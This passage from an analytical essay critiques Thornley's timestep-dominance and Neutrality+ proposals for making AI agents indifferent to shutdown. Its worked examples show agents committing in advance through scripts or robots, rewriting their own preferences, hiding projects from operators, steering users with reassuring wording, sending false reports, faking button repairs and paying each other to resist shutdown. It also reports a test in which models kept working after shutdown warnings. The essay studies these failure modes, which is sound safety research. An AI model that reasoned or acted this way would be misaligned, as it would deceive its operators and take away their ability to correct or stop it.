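Software may also make commitment easy. Before nine o'clock, an agent that rents its own server could schedule a script to renew the lease if the market is rich and cancel it if the market is poor. The agent would then have nothing left to do after the news, so timestep dominance could not stop it later unless it preferred to spend something on cancelling the script.

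### Agents that keep to their plans

The point about binding is also in tension with Thornley's defence against money pumps, which relies on agents being resolute. A fully resolute agent can manage the news without a robot or a script. It can decide before nine o'clock to resist on rich days and then do so, even though by then it would prefer not to.

A weaker kind of resoluteness, such as Petersen's rule, would avoid this. To escape the pumps that exploit gaps, an agent has to stick to its plan only when it has no preference between sticking to it and abandoning it, so it can drop the plan whenever it comes to prefer something else. Such an agent will refuse a noon run worth 4 after giving up one worth 5, and it will also leave the button alone after the news arrives.

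But the weaker kind leaves the agent open to another sort of pump. Thornley notes in a footnote that agents like his violate a standard axiom of decision theory called Independence. If an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, Independence requires it still to prefer X when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third lottery, Z. Here is his example:

- X yields ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
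- Y yields ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z yields ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

Given the earlier shutdown, X and Y are both worth 1. Given the later one, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 5, so the agent prefers X. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z or the lottery it has picked. Given the later shutdown, picking X is now worth (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.83, and picking Y is worth (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.9, or about 2.78 (own working). The agent therefore wants to pick Y before the toss and switch to X if the toss doesn't give it Z.

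An agent that changes its mind like this can predictably lose money. After the toss, someone could charge it a little to switch from Y to X, though it could have done better by committing to Y at the start. Y also makes early shutdown less likely, but the agent has to give something up to get it. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of such losses might lead an agent to modify itself to prefer Y to X, and that it would then resist shutdown when resisting yields Y. So a rule that evaluates each length separately can give an agent a reason to change its preferences, even if preference gaps alone do not.

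This kind of pressure is also not ruled out by Thornley's argument that trammelling can't reverse an existing preference, which may well hold for repeated choice. A commitment made before the news can have the same effect as a reversed preference, because the agent ends up carrying out something it would reject if it were free to choose again.

### Whether the commitments would be open and harmless

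Thornley thinks that people would usually notice an agent trying to bind itself. An agent that doesn't care how likely each length is has no reason to pay for secrecy that only makes early shutdown less likely. In his example, the agent can build its robot covertly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down immediately, the open method leaves it better off at every length it might run. It therefore builds the robot openly, and its operators almost certainly shut it down.

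This argument depends on what the operators do when they find the robot. Suppose they dismantle it and let the agent carry on (own working). Building openly costs 10 cents and building covertly costs 20 cents. Given shutdown at timestep 3, the agent makes $1.90 by building openly and $1.80 by building covertly. Given shutdown at timestep 4, it expects 2.50 − 0.10 = $2.40 by building openly, because the robot will be gone, and 3.33 − 0.20 = $3.13 by building covertly. Building openly therefore no longer timestep-dominates building covertly. Secrecy now protects the agent's earnings as well as changing the chance of shutdown, and the agent can pay the extra 10 cents for that protection without violating timestep dominance. Operators who want agents to be open about such devices should perhaps shut an agent down whenever they find one, even if removing the device would solve the immediate problem.

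Thornley also expects that agents which find an easy and secret way to bind themselves will mostly make a fairly benign commitment to shut themselves down at once unless the news is very good. The trading example supports him up to a point (own working). If the agent can guarantee a noon shutdown on every poor day, only runs on rich days last until midnight, and each of those is worth 10. Its expected utility given midnight is then 10, compared with 8.4 from the side bet. Resisting on rich days as well would not raise it further.

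A realistic agent can't be completely sure that its arrangement will work. If the arrangement fails on 1% of the poor days when the operators would have let the agent run, the agent's expected utility given midnight is (0.1 × 10 + 0.004 × 2) ÷ 0.104, or about 9.69. If it also resists on rich days, this rises to (0.4 × 10 + 0.004 × 2) ÷ 0.404, or about 9.92. The extra gain of 0.23 is small enough that a modest loss of utility could outweigh it.

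So an unconstrained agent would probably do more to cause shutdowns than to prevent them. That is certainly safer than the reverse, but it is still a poor result for the operators, whose agent now works past noon on only about one day in ten. It also violates the condition that the agent shouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. Thornley adds that even if the agent does commit to resisting shutdown on the very best news, it will resist only as often as such news arrives. That may be rare if there are many grades of news, but in the trading example it happens every second day.

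### Would an agent remove its own gaps?

An agent has a reason to protect its preferences but seems to have none to protect its preference gaps. When a planning agent turns a gap into a preference, it doesn't later do anything it disprefers before the change, so it has no objection to the change. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley concedes that "indifference to completing preferences" remains an issue for his proposal.

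If an agent chooses at random when it has no preference, its lack of a preference about filling a gap does little to keep the gap open. Suppose the agent gives up nothing by filling the gap, gets ten opportunities to do so, and takes each with probability 1/2. The chance that the gap is still open afterwards is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1% (own working). The process is also hard to reverse, because an agent that has acquired a preference has a reason to protect it.

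Thornley's later suggestion, that filling a gap uses up resources and gains nothing at any length, works well in this case. If filling the gap uses even a small amount of resources at each length and brings no benefit, leaving it open timestep-dominates filling it, so a TD-agent will refuse all ten opportunities.

The side bet is a harder test, because filling a gap can bring a benefit. Suppose that before nine o'clock the trading agent rewrites its preferences so that it values every midnight run at 5 less than before, puts these values on the same scale as noon runs, and maximises expected utility (own working). A midnight run is then worth 5 on a rich day and −3 on a poor day, and a noon run is still worth 1. Resisting or causing a shutdown lowers the value of either run by 0.1. On a rich day, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 and resisting is worth 0.2 × 0.9 +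 0.8 × 4.9 = 4.1, so the agent resists. On a poor day, leaving the button alone is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2 and causing a shutdown is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−3.1) = 0.1, so it causes one. With these preferences, the agent carries out the whole side bet without needing a robot, a script or resolve.

By the agent's original preferences, this raises its expected utility given midnight from 3.6 to 8.3 and lowers it given noon from 1 to 0.9. So in this case, filling the gap does gain something at one of the lengths. If the rewriting itself lowers expected utility a little further, neither keeping the gap nor filling it timestep-dominates the other.

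The gain comes from the policy of running late on rich days and stopping early on poor ones. An agent that could adopt this policy and stick to it would gain just as much without filling its gaps. The new preference is useful only to an agent that would otherwise abandon the policy after hearing the news, and for that agent it serves the same purpose as the robot. Thornley is therefore right that a gap isn't a handicap in itself. But a TD-agent is handicapped by being unable to rely on itself to carry out plans it made before the news, and filling the gap can fix that.

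The agent's choice of fix matters a great deal to its operators. A script that renews a lease on rich days affects one decision, and the operators can delete it. But an agent that has rewritten its preferences will compare noon with midnight in every later choice, including those unrelated to the evening market, and it will have a reason to stop anyone from changing its preferences back.

Thornley expects that artificial agents will find it difficult and expensive to modify their own preferences, and that developers can make it more so. That seems reasonable for an agent that can't reach its own parameters or start a training run. He expects a similar difficulty for agents that build other agents to work for them. An agent can easily copy itself, but the copies will have the same preference gaps. To make a capable helper without gaps, it would have to retrain a copy and find a way to make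 that copy do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible kind of shutdown resistance. In reply to a question, though, Thornley conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create helpers that people can shut down. A side bet also may not need a capable helper, since a short script might be enough.

Developers could also produce this behaviour by accident. In the trading example, an agent that leaves the button alone earns 2.3 on average, and one that makes the free side bet earns 4.7. Training that rewards average earnings will tend to favour the second agent. Thornley plans to give agents less reward for repeating the same length, but this wouldn't discourage the side bet, because each length still comes up half the time.

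The pop-up questions that Thornley proposes for training timestep dominance, in which "yes" is always the dominated answer, also wouldn't reveal a side bet. Developers could add a question that offers, for a small fee, to make late shutdown more likely on profitable days and less likely on other days. But "yes" wouldn't be a dominated answer, so developers would need some other reason to mark it wrong.

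## When resisting shutdown costs nothing or pays

Thornley assumes that resisting shutdown always leaves an agent worse off in some way and never better off, whatever the shutdown time. His critics have found several kinds of exception.

Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 5 to an agent if shutdown comes at noon and 20 if it comes at midnight. Suppose also that resisting makes a midnight shutdown much more likely (own working). The table shows what resisting might be worth.

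| Resistance | Value given noon | Value given midnight | What a TD-agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 in the morning | 4 | 19 | Must not resist |
| Costs 1 in the afternoon | 5 | 19 | Must not resist |
| Costs nothing | 5 | 20 | May do either |
| Costs 1 in the morning, brings in 6 in the afternoon | 4 | 25 | May do either |
| Saves 1 in the morning | 6 | 21 | Must resist |

None of these results depends on the agent preferring midnight to noon. If the same act made noon more likely instead of midnight, the values and the implications of timestep dominance would be the same. An agent that had lost its preference gap and come to prefer midnight would treat the two acts differently. So the exceptions are not cases of trammelling, and an agent could satisfy POST perfectly and still frustrate its operators in these ways.

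### Free resistance

The commenter who proposed the side bet notes that an agent not working at full capacity has spare moments when it could resist shutdown without taking anything away from its task. Another commenter describes a case that is harder to prevent. An agent that is very good at persuasion can finish a sentence in two ways that serve its current goal equally well, but one of them makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. If the agent gets many such opportunities, it might without any extra effort talk its users out of ever shutting it down.

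Thornley replies first that developers can probably make resistance cost the agent something. For example, they could credit the agent for any computing time it leaves unused, so that spare time has value. Even a tiny cost is enough, because the agent has nothing to gain from resisting given either shutdown time. But choosing one wording over another uses no resource that developers could easily put a cost on, and Thornley concedes that they may not always be able to create one.

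His second reply is that a POST-agent has no preference between the two wordings and will choose at random. It therefore won't reliably delay shutdown rather than hasten it.

Choosing at random keeps the agent from tending to run longer only if it has as many opportunities to hasten shutdown as to delay it, with no loss either way. Suppose an agent writes ten reports, choosing at random each time between a neutral wording and a reassuring one, and each reassuring report cuts the chance of shutdown by 5% of its current value (own working). On average, the chance falls to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, of what it would have been. If the agent chooses at random among these two and an equally good alarming wording that raises the chance by 5%, the average chance doesn't change, so the agent doesn't tend to run longer. Its choices still reduce the operators' control over any particular shutdown.

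Exact ties are also rare, and random choice protects the operators only when the options are tied. If the reassuring wording helps with the agent's task even slightly given each shutdown time, perhaps because reassured users are more cooperative, a TD-agent must choose it.

If the agent reliably picked the reassuring wording even when the options were equal, that would be evidence that it had come to prefer longer runs.

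### Late costs and expensive alternatives

The commenter who mentioned spare capacity also imagines an agent working on a plan whose quality will matter only in the distant future. If the agent is going to be shut down tomorrow, it loses nothing by diverting some computing power from planning to gaining control of the button.

Delaying the cost of resistance doesn't by itself make resistance acceptable to a TD-agent, as the second row of the table shows. But suppose resistance also makes the later run more valuable. Then, as with the side bet, the agent must resist if the cost falls only in the afternoon and is smaller than the gain, but it is free not to resist if the cost falls in the morning. Developers who want to make resistance costly should therefore impose the cost before the earliest time they might shut the agent down.

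Resisting shutdown sometimes takes fewer resources than not resisting. The same commenter points out that a shutdown button may stop working if nobody maintains it, and that an agent may save resources by letting it fail. Suppose that maintaining the button lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whichever of the two shutdown times occurs (own working). The agent then gets 4 or 19 if it maintains the button and 5 or 20 if it neglects it, so a TD-agent must neglect it. The commenter's other example is lying. If inventing data takes fewer resources than collecting it, an agent can save resources by sending its operators a false report that also happens to discourage them from pressing the button.

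In these cases, the principle meant to stop the agent from interfering with the shutdown button works against the operators, even though the agent still has a preference gap between trajectories of different lengths. The agent would be just as ready to neglect a fault that was about to shut it down early.

Thornley accepts that timestep dominance won't make an agent repair its button. He thinks developers will have to train repair as a separate goal, but that this will be easier with a POST-agent than with an agent that simply maximises the money it makes. Both agents have a reason to avoid acquiring this goal, because repairs use up resources. The money-maximising agent also has a reason that the POST-agent lacks, because a working button makes early shutdown more likely.

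Thornley imagines that repairing the button requires connecting ten wires, but that training has given the agent an urge it can satisfy by connecting nine. The money-maximiser has a strong incentive to stop at nine, because that leaves the button broken. Thornley says the POST-agent has no such incentive, provided that the fake repair takes as many resources as the real one.

That condition can easily fail. If connecting each wire lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, stopping at nine leaves it 0.1 better off given every shutdown time, so a TD-agent must stop at nine (own working). POST removes one motive for a fake repair, probably the stronger one, but developers still need to make sure that a real repair satisfies the urge with less loss of utility than a fake one.

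### Concealment that pays

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Thornley's proposal. Agents often avoid shutdown by hiding things from people, and hiding something can benefit an agent even if it isn't going to be shut down.

Suppose an agent has a long-term project that its operators would oppose, such as building a successor to carry on its work (Greenblatt's example). If the operators find out, they will try to shut the agent down, and even if they fail, they will obstruct the project. Like the robot that operators would dismantle, the agent therefore has a reason for secrecy that doesn't depend on wanting to run longer.

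For example, suppose the project yields a benefit only if the agent runs until midnight, and hiding it reduces the total value by 0.1 (own working). If the agent is shut down at noon, working openly is worth 1 and hiding is worth 0.9. If it is shut down at midnight, working openly is worth 5, because the operators obstruct the project, and hiding is worth 11.9. Neither option timestep-dominates the other. A TD-agent may hide the project, and it probably will if it has some further rule that weighs large gains against small losses. Greenblatt notes that an agent with no further preferences wouldn't have this problem, but he thinks its failure to invest would cripple it.

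Hiding the project also makes a noon shutdown much less likely. That side effect plays no part in the comparison, so the agent still has no preference between shutdown at noon and shutdown at midnight. Greenblatt grants that the interference is technically incidental, but he doesn't think "incidental" fits an agent that is deliberately deceiving people.

Thornley replies that if the agent worked openly and its operators left it running, this would suggest that people were more willing to cooperate than the agent had thought, and so that its prospects were better. Working openly might then be better given a late shutdown as well as an early one, and if so, a TD-agent would have to work openly.

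Suppose that operators who approve of the project help with it, making the midnight run worth 15, and that operators who object but fail to stop the agent obstruct the project, making the run worth 5 (own working). Let *q* be the probability that the operators approve, given that the agent works openly and is still running at midnight. Under that condition, working openly is worth 15*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 10*q*, which is more than 11.9 if *q* is greater than 0.69. So the reply can succeed, but only if the agent thinks approval is a much more likely reason for its survival than a failed attempt to stop it.

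### Dependence on unlikely suppositions

Greenblatt finds it very unclear why people would fail to shut down an agent that had openly done something terrible. But the agent's behaviour can depend on how it explains this unlikely failure.

In the example, suppose that working openly leads to a noon shutdown with probability 0.99 (own working). The agent has to divide the other 0.01 between the operators approving and the button failing. If it gives 0.008 to approval and 0.002 to button failure, *q* is 0.8 and working openly is worth 13 given midnight, so timestep dominance requires the agent to work openly. If it moves 0.006 from approval to button failure, *q* is 0.2, working openly is worth 7, and timestep dominance allows the agent to hide the project.

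Thornley answers that TD-agents are in much the same position as agents that maximise expected utility, because both strictly have to consider extremely unlikely cases and both can use rules of thumb in practice. But mistakes about these cases affect an expected utility maximiser much less. In the example, the swap changes the maximiser's valuation of working openly by only 0.01 × (13 − 7) = 0.06, because the case is so unlikely. A TD-agent evaluates the midnight run separately, without discounting it for being unlikely, so the same mistake can reverse what the agent is required to do.

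Developers would also struggle to correct the mistake. When Greenblatt asked whether timestep dominance should use the agent's own probabilities or more objective ones, Thornley chose the agent's own. He thinks developers can be fairly confident about the relevant beliefs because agents need them to do well in training. For instance, a capable agent will know that it can't use the same resources both to resist shutdown and to pursue its goals. This is a good answer for ordinary costs. But as Greenblatt points out, training would never include a case where people let gross misconduct pass, so an agent could do well in training whatever it believed about why they might.

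In practice, Thornley expects an agent to begin with a simple rule against giving something up to shift probability between shutdown times. He thinks timestep dominance is the natural replacement if the agent later reflects on that rule. The simple rule is easier to follow because the agent needn't imagine improbable events. But it doesn't clearly forbid hiding the project, since the agent gives up the 0.1 to protect the project and gets the later shutdown as a side effect.

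Greenblatt considers a remedy in which people commit, with some small probability, to let the agent run permanently and do whatever it wants. If this commitment were much more likely than any other reason for leaving a badly behaved agent running, an agent that supposed it would survive could also suppose that nobody would obstruct it. It would then have no reason to hide. Greenblatt thinks the remedy has serious problems. He adds that if people could make such commitments and train agents to care about them, they could use the same ability to make AI safe more simply.

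He calls his objection a worst-case counterexample and doesn't claim its exact assumptions are realistic. The counterexample shows that the drawbacks of hiding aren't enough to guarantee openness. It's harder to say how often real agents would face such a choice, but many ambitious projects would go better if the people who might object didn't know about them.

### Thornley's later replies

In 2025 Thornley discussed a related case in which an agent takes its own survival as evidence of its power. The numbers are the same as for Leave and Block, except that resisting is worth 10 instead of 2 given the later shutdown. It is worth more because an agent that has resisted successfully is probably more powerful than it thought and can expect to achieve more. Timestep dominance therefore no longer requires the agent to leave the button alone.

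Thornley expects good news about human cooperation to outweigh good news about the agent's power in most cases, because agents will probably be more uncertain about people than about themselves. He also argues that surviving after hardly trying to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make as little effort as possible. In his example, that effort raises the chance of a later shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. As the agent learns more about itself and about people, it will learn less from surviving, while resisting will still use up resources.

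The point about effort works well when the agent gains nothing from resisting except good news. But concealment protects the project, and may do so with very little effort. Experience doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent that becomes more certain that its operators would obstruct the project has a stronger reason to hide it.

Thornley also suggests making resistance worse for the agent. People could refuse to trade with agents they catch resisting, or train agents to be averse to it. Even a weak and patchy aversion would make resistance worse for the agent in more situations, but it does little when the gain from resisting is large. In the concealment example, hiding is worth 6.9 more than working openly given midnight, so timestep dominance rules out hiding only if these measures reduce its value by at least 6.9 (own working).

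Some evidence suggests that current models defer to shutdown instructions unevenly. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models still answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down, which suggests that confusion was part of the problem. These results make it plausible that developers can give agents some aversion to resisting. They don't show how strong that aversion would be when an agent had a valuable project to protect, because the models in the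 test had only maths problems to finish.

### Agents that pay each other

An agent can also gain from resisting shutdown because someone rewards it. A commenter on Thornley's proposal imagines two agents that agree to compensate each other for resisting. Suppose resisting lowers agent B's utility by 1 and agent A offers B compensation worth 1.5 (own working). If B is sure to receive the compensation no matter when it is shut down, it gains 0.5 overall given each possible shutdown time, so it must resist. A may make the offer because B's continued work helps A given at least one of A's own possible shutdown times, so neither agent needs a preference about how long it runs itself.

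Thornley takes this concern seriously, but he replies that A wouldn't give up anything to hide its offer, so people could notice the offer and shut A down. Nobody would then compensate B, so it would stop resisting.

This may work for two TD-agents acting alone. But the commenter also mentions a third party without POST preferences, which might finance the payments and would have a strong reason to hide them. B could then still expect to be paid after people shut A down. Greenblatt's objection applies here too, because A may be willing to give something up for secrecy if it protects B's useful work as well as delaying shutdown. More generally, Thornley worries that other agents might get TD-agents to do undesirable things for very small payments.

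### Interference as a by-product

Thornley defines resisting shutdown as *trying* to prevent people from pressing the button, so his claim that resistance is always timestep-dominated doesn't cover interference that an agent causes while doing something else. In his example, an agent that wants to make money builds a lemonade stand in the best place for selling lemonade, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button, so nobody can press the button.

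If the stand earns $10 on the button and $9 in the next best place, whatever the shutdown time, a TD-agent must build it on the button (own working). Its operators then can't use the button, even though the preference gap is intact and the agent would be just as willing to build there if the stand's weight held the button down.

Thornley is optimistic about such cases because the agent isn't trying to defeat its operators. If they move the button, the agent won't go after it. In 2025 he added that developers could set up several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it would be very unlikely to block them all by chance. If the agent had an independent 10% chance of accidentally blocking each of three buttons, it would have a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of blocking all three (own working).

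This is ordinary safety engineering, and it should work well against side effects that block only one button, such as a badly placed lemonade stand. It is less effective when a single side effect can disable every button. For example, all three buttons may depend on somebody noticing that the agent is doing harm. If the agent has a 10% chance of sending a false report because it takes less work than an accurate one, and the report convinces everyone that nothing is wrong, the chance that nobody presses any button is at least 10%, however many buttons there are.

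## Choosing among options that timestep dominance leaves open

Timestep dominance settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other given every shutdown time, and in many ordinary choices neither option is. In Thornley's example, an agent can Spend or Invest. Spend yields a utility of 1 at timestep 1 and nothing afterwards. Invest yields nothing at timestep 1 and 10 at every later timestep until shutdown. Either way, there is a small chance of shutdown at each timestep.

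If shutdown comes at timestep 2, Spend is better, by 1 to 0. If it comes at timestep 3, Invest is better, by 10 to 1, and its lead grows by 10 with every further timestep. So neither option timestep-dominates the other. This is a good result, because almost any investment leaves an agent worse off if it stops before the investment pays, and a principle that ruled out every such loss would rule out investing. But a useful agent has to choose Invest reliably, so it needs a second rule for the choices that timestep dominance leaves open.

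### Maximising expected total utility

In 2024 Thornley and Petersen were still working out the second rule. One candidate was to discard every timestep-dominated option and then maximise expected total utility among the rest. An agent following this rule chooses Invest. However, expected total utility depends on how likely each trajectory length is, so the rule can again give the agent a motive to run longer.

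For example, suppose the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or block it, and Block is made slightly more rewarding (own working). Leave still has a 0.9 probability of early shutdown, worth 1, and a 0.1 probability of late shutdown, worth 3. Block has a 0.1 probability of early shutdown, worth 0, and a 0.9 probability of late shutdown, worth 3.01. Neither option now dominates the other. The expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for Leave and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3.01 = 2.709 for Block, so the agent blocks the button.

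Block's advantage comes entirely from making the longer run more likely. If blocking didn't change the chance of late shutdown, Block would be worth only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3.01 = 0.301. If Block were worth exactly 3 given late shutdown, Leave would dominate it and the agent would leave the button alone. The extra 0.01 lets Block pass the first test, and then the whole shift in probability counts in its favour.

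The rule also produces circular preferences (own working). Take the original Block, worth 0 or 2, with an expected total of 1.8. Add a third option, Borrow, worth −1 given early shutdown and 4 given late shutdown, each with probability 0.5, for an expected total of 1.5. The agent prefers Leave to Block because Leave dominates it. Borrow neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the other options, so the agent compares expected totals and prefers Block to Borrow and Borrow to Leave. Someone could charge it a small fee to swap Leave for Borrow, another to swap Borrow for Block, and a third to swap Block for Leave. This is a forcing money pump, and an agent that wanted to escape it would have a reason to change its preferences.

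### Neutrality+

Thornley's 2025 paper replaces this candidate with Neutrality+. Write X*ₜ* for the sublottery that X yields given shutdown at time *t*, and *uₜ*(X*ₜ*) for its expected utility according to the agent's utility function for runs of that length. The rule is then:

- Suppose that lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of trajectory lengths.
- If the sum of *uₜ*(X*ₜ*) over those lengths is greater than the sum of *uₜ*(Y*ₜ*), the agent reliably chooses X over Y.

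An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length before adding. A neutral+ agent leaves those probabilities out, but it still uses probabilities *within* each length, so it cares whether a midnight run is likely to go well.

If a unit of utility counts equally at both lengths, dividing each sum by two gives an average. Leave averages (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2 and the changed Block averages (0 + 3.01) ÷ 2 = 1.505, so the agent leaves the button alone. Averaging also removes the circle of preferences, because options ranked by a single number can't form one. Leave ranks first with 2, then Borrow with 1.5 and the original Block with 1.

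### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley derives the rule in three stages, each of which adds conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

He first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, to show that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Suppose two lotteries have no length in common. POST implies that the agent has no preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other. Under a condition called Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. So the agent has no preference between these lotteries.

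Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder. Thornley assumes that if the agent had any preferences between such lotteries, it would have them in the clearest cases. In these cases, the agent prefers one lottery's outcome in nearly every circumstance and never prefers the other's. He then shows that these preferences would form a cycle. His example has three equally likely circumstances, and for simplicity counts two out of three as "nearly every". At any given length, the agent wants as much money as possible.

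| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A beats B in the first two circumstances, and in the third the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. B beats C in the first and third. Each later option also beats the next in two circumstances and never loses, and F beats A in the same way. An agent without circular preferences therefore can't have preferences in all these cases. Thornley assumes that the agent has preferences either in all such cases or in none, so it has none between lotteries that share only some lengths. However, an agent might have a few such preferences and lack the others, which would be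 untidy but not obviously incompetent.

Thornley next considers whether an agent would pay to shift probability between options. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, and the person at the counter offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, and that it would be odd to let the wheel decide on Monday and pay to influence it on Tuesday. He generalises this into a condition on competent agents, abbreviated ILPACS, under which an agent that has no preference between certain lotteries won't pay to shift probability between them. Since a POST-agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, it won't pay to shift probability between lengths. Thornley's 2025 name for this result is Neutrality, and it is closely related to timestep dominance.

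The last stage derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality. Thornley assumes that, among lotteries of any single length, the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), so a utility function can represent its preferences at that length. The agent also needs an exchange rate between gains at different lengths, transitive preferences overall, and a weak version of Independence for indifference. This last condition applies when each length has the same probability in one lottery as in the other. The agent is then indifferent between the two lotteries exactly when it is indifferent between their mixtures with the same third lottery.

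Leave and the changed Block can illustrate the proof (own working, using Thornley's method). Suppose lottery A gives an even chance of an early run worth 0.9 and a late run worth 3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Leave to A because Leave is better given early shutdown and equal given late shutdown. Moving 0.1 of utility from A's early run to its late one gives A*, worth 0.8 or 3.1. The agent is indifferent between A and A* because they have the same probabilities and the loss at one length equals the gain at the other. But A* is better than Block at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A* to Block. By transitivity, it prefers Leave to Block. With more lengths or bigger differences, the proof repeats the middle step until the rebalanced lottery is at least as good as the option it is compared with at every length and better at one or more.

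### Conditions that are too general

In the January 2026 version of the paper, two of these conditions are too strong to be consistent with the conclusion (own working). Let P yield an early run worth 1 or a late run worth 3, and let Q yield an early run worth 2 or a late run worth 2, with equal probabilities in each case. Averaging the early and late values with equal weight gives 2 for both, so a neutral+ agent is indifferent. Suppose we then replace each with a coin toss between it and a certain early run worth 1. With P, early runs are still worth 1 and late runs 3, so the average is still 2. With Q, late runs are still worth 2, but early runs are now worth (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, so the average falls to 1.67. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with P, although the weak version of Independence requires indifference.

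The ice cream condition (ILPACS) also conflicts with Neutrality+. Suppose one lottery yields an early run worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a late run worth 0 otherwise, while another yields a late run worth 10 with probability 0.9 and an early run worth 0 otherwise. Each averages 5 across the two lengths, so the agent is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss between the lotteries is worth 9 at each length, because worthless runs are then rare at both. A wheel that picks the first lottery 99% of the time averages only about 5.4. A neutral+ agent would therefore give up 1 unit at each length to make the wheel fair, which ILPACS forbids.

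The theorem still holds under narrower versions of both conditions. Its proof needs ILPACS only for lotteries that each contain a single length, and the other condition only for mixtures that leave the relative chances of the original lengths unchanged. But the narrower conditions are harder to justify as requirements of competence in general. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach the ice cream principle, because an agent that bribes a barista to hand over one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money. An agent that learned this principle without exceptions couldn't follow Neutrality+, so developers would need to check which version it had learned.

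### How developers set the weights

Comparing Leave and Block required counting a unit of early utility the same as a unit of late utility. The agent's preferences at each separate length don't determine how these units compare. A utility function for noon runs lets us compare gains at noon with each other, but not with gains at midnight.

Thornley sets the comparison using the Ramsey Yardstick, a method he adapts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Developers give the agent a choice between two lotteries, each with an even chance of a one-timestep run or a two-timestep run. In the first, the short run makes $1 and the long run makes nothing. In the second, the short run makes nothing and the long run makes $1 at its second timestep. If the agent is indifferent, an extra dollar counts the same at both lengths. To produce indifference rather than a preference gap, developers first train the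 agent to choose between the lotteries at random, then train it to reliably choose whichever lottery is improved. For example, it should always take the first lottery if that lottery's short run makes $2 instead of $1. Thornley proves that, given his other conditions, one such pair settles the exchange rate for all gains at the two lengths.

The weights needn't be equal. If developers want the agent to act as if one length were half as likely as another, they can train it to treat an extra dollar at the first as equal to 50 cents at the second. A neutral+ agent therefore behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chance of each length, and developers choose the chances it acts on.

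This choice matters for safety. Let *w* be the weight on early shutdown and 1 − *w* the weight on late shutdown (own working). Leave is worth *w* + 3(1 − *w*), and the changed Block is worth 3.01(1 − *w*). The agent leaves the button alone only if *w* exceeds about 0.0099. If developers train the agent to act as if early shutdown had a one-in-a-thousand chance, it will block the button.

They have a reason to choose a low weight, because it makes the agent patient. In the 2025 paper's version of Spend and Invest, one action adds $1 to the user's account immediately, and the other adds $3 a timestep later if the agent is still running. The agent invests if 3(1 − *w*) is more than 1, which means *w* must be below two-thirds (own working). A wide range of weights therefore lets the agent make this investment and still leave the button alone. But if the investment returns only $1.01, it loses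 $1 given early shutdown and gains a cent given late shutdown, exactly like the changed Block. The agent will then make both choices or neither, because Neutrality+ does not distinguish resisting shutdown from a poor investment with the same returns.

An agent that uses equal weights is less cautious than it seems when there are many possible lengths. Suppose shutdown could come at any of 1,000 timesteps, and by resisting, the agent loses 1 unit if shutdown comes at the first timestep but gains a net 0.01 if it comes at any of the others (own working). The gains add up to 9.99, so the agent resists. If there is no last possible shutdown time, equal weights don't work, since even Spend, worth 1 at every length, has an infinite sum. Thornley proposes scaling the weights carefully to solve this. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, Spend is worth 1 and Invest is worth 10 (own working), so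 the agent invests, but half the weight is on the earliest shutdown.

Fixed weights also make an agent less useful in a way that Thorstad's objection doesn't cover. His tax-dodger ignores how his choice affects his chance of jail, but a neutral+ agent ignores even chances it cannot influence. Suppose early shutdown has a probability of 0.99 whether the agent takes $1 now or invests it for $3 later (own working). Investing yields 3 cents on average, but an agent with equal weights still invests. Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman because their agents would make long-term investments even when shutdown would almost certainly come first. Developers can prevent this mistake in situations where the chances of shutdown are close to the agent's weights, but the same weights will be wrong for other situations.

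### When resistance pays

Timestep dominance permits the costly side bet, in which an agent arranges to run late on rich days and stop early on poor ones, but Neutrality+ requires it. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 given that the agent stops at noon and 3.6 given that it stops at midnight, an average of 2.3. The bet is worth 0.9 and 8.3, an average of 4.6, so with equal weights the agent takes it (own working). It takes the bet unless more than about 98% of the weight is on noon.

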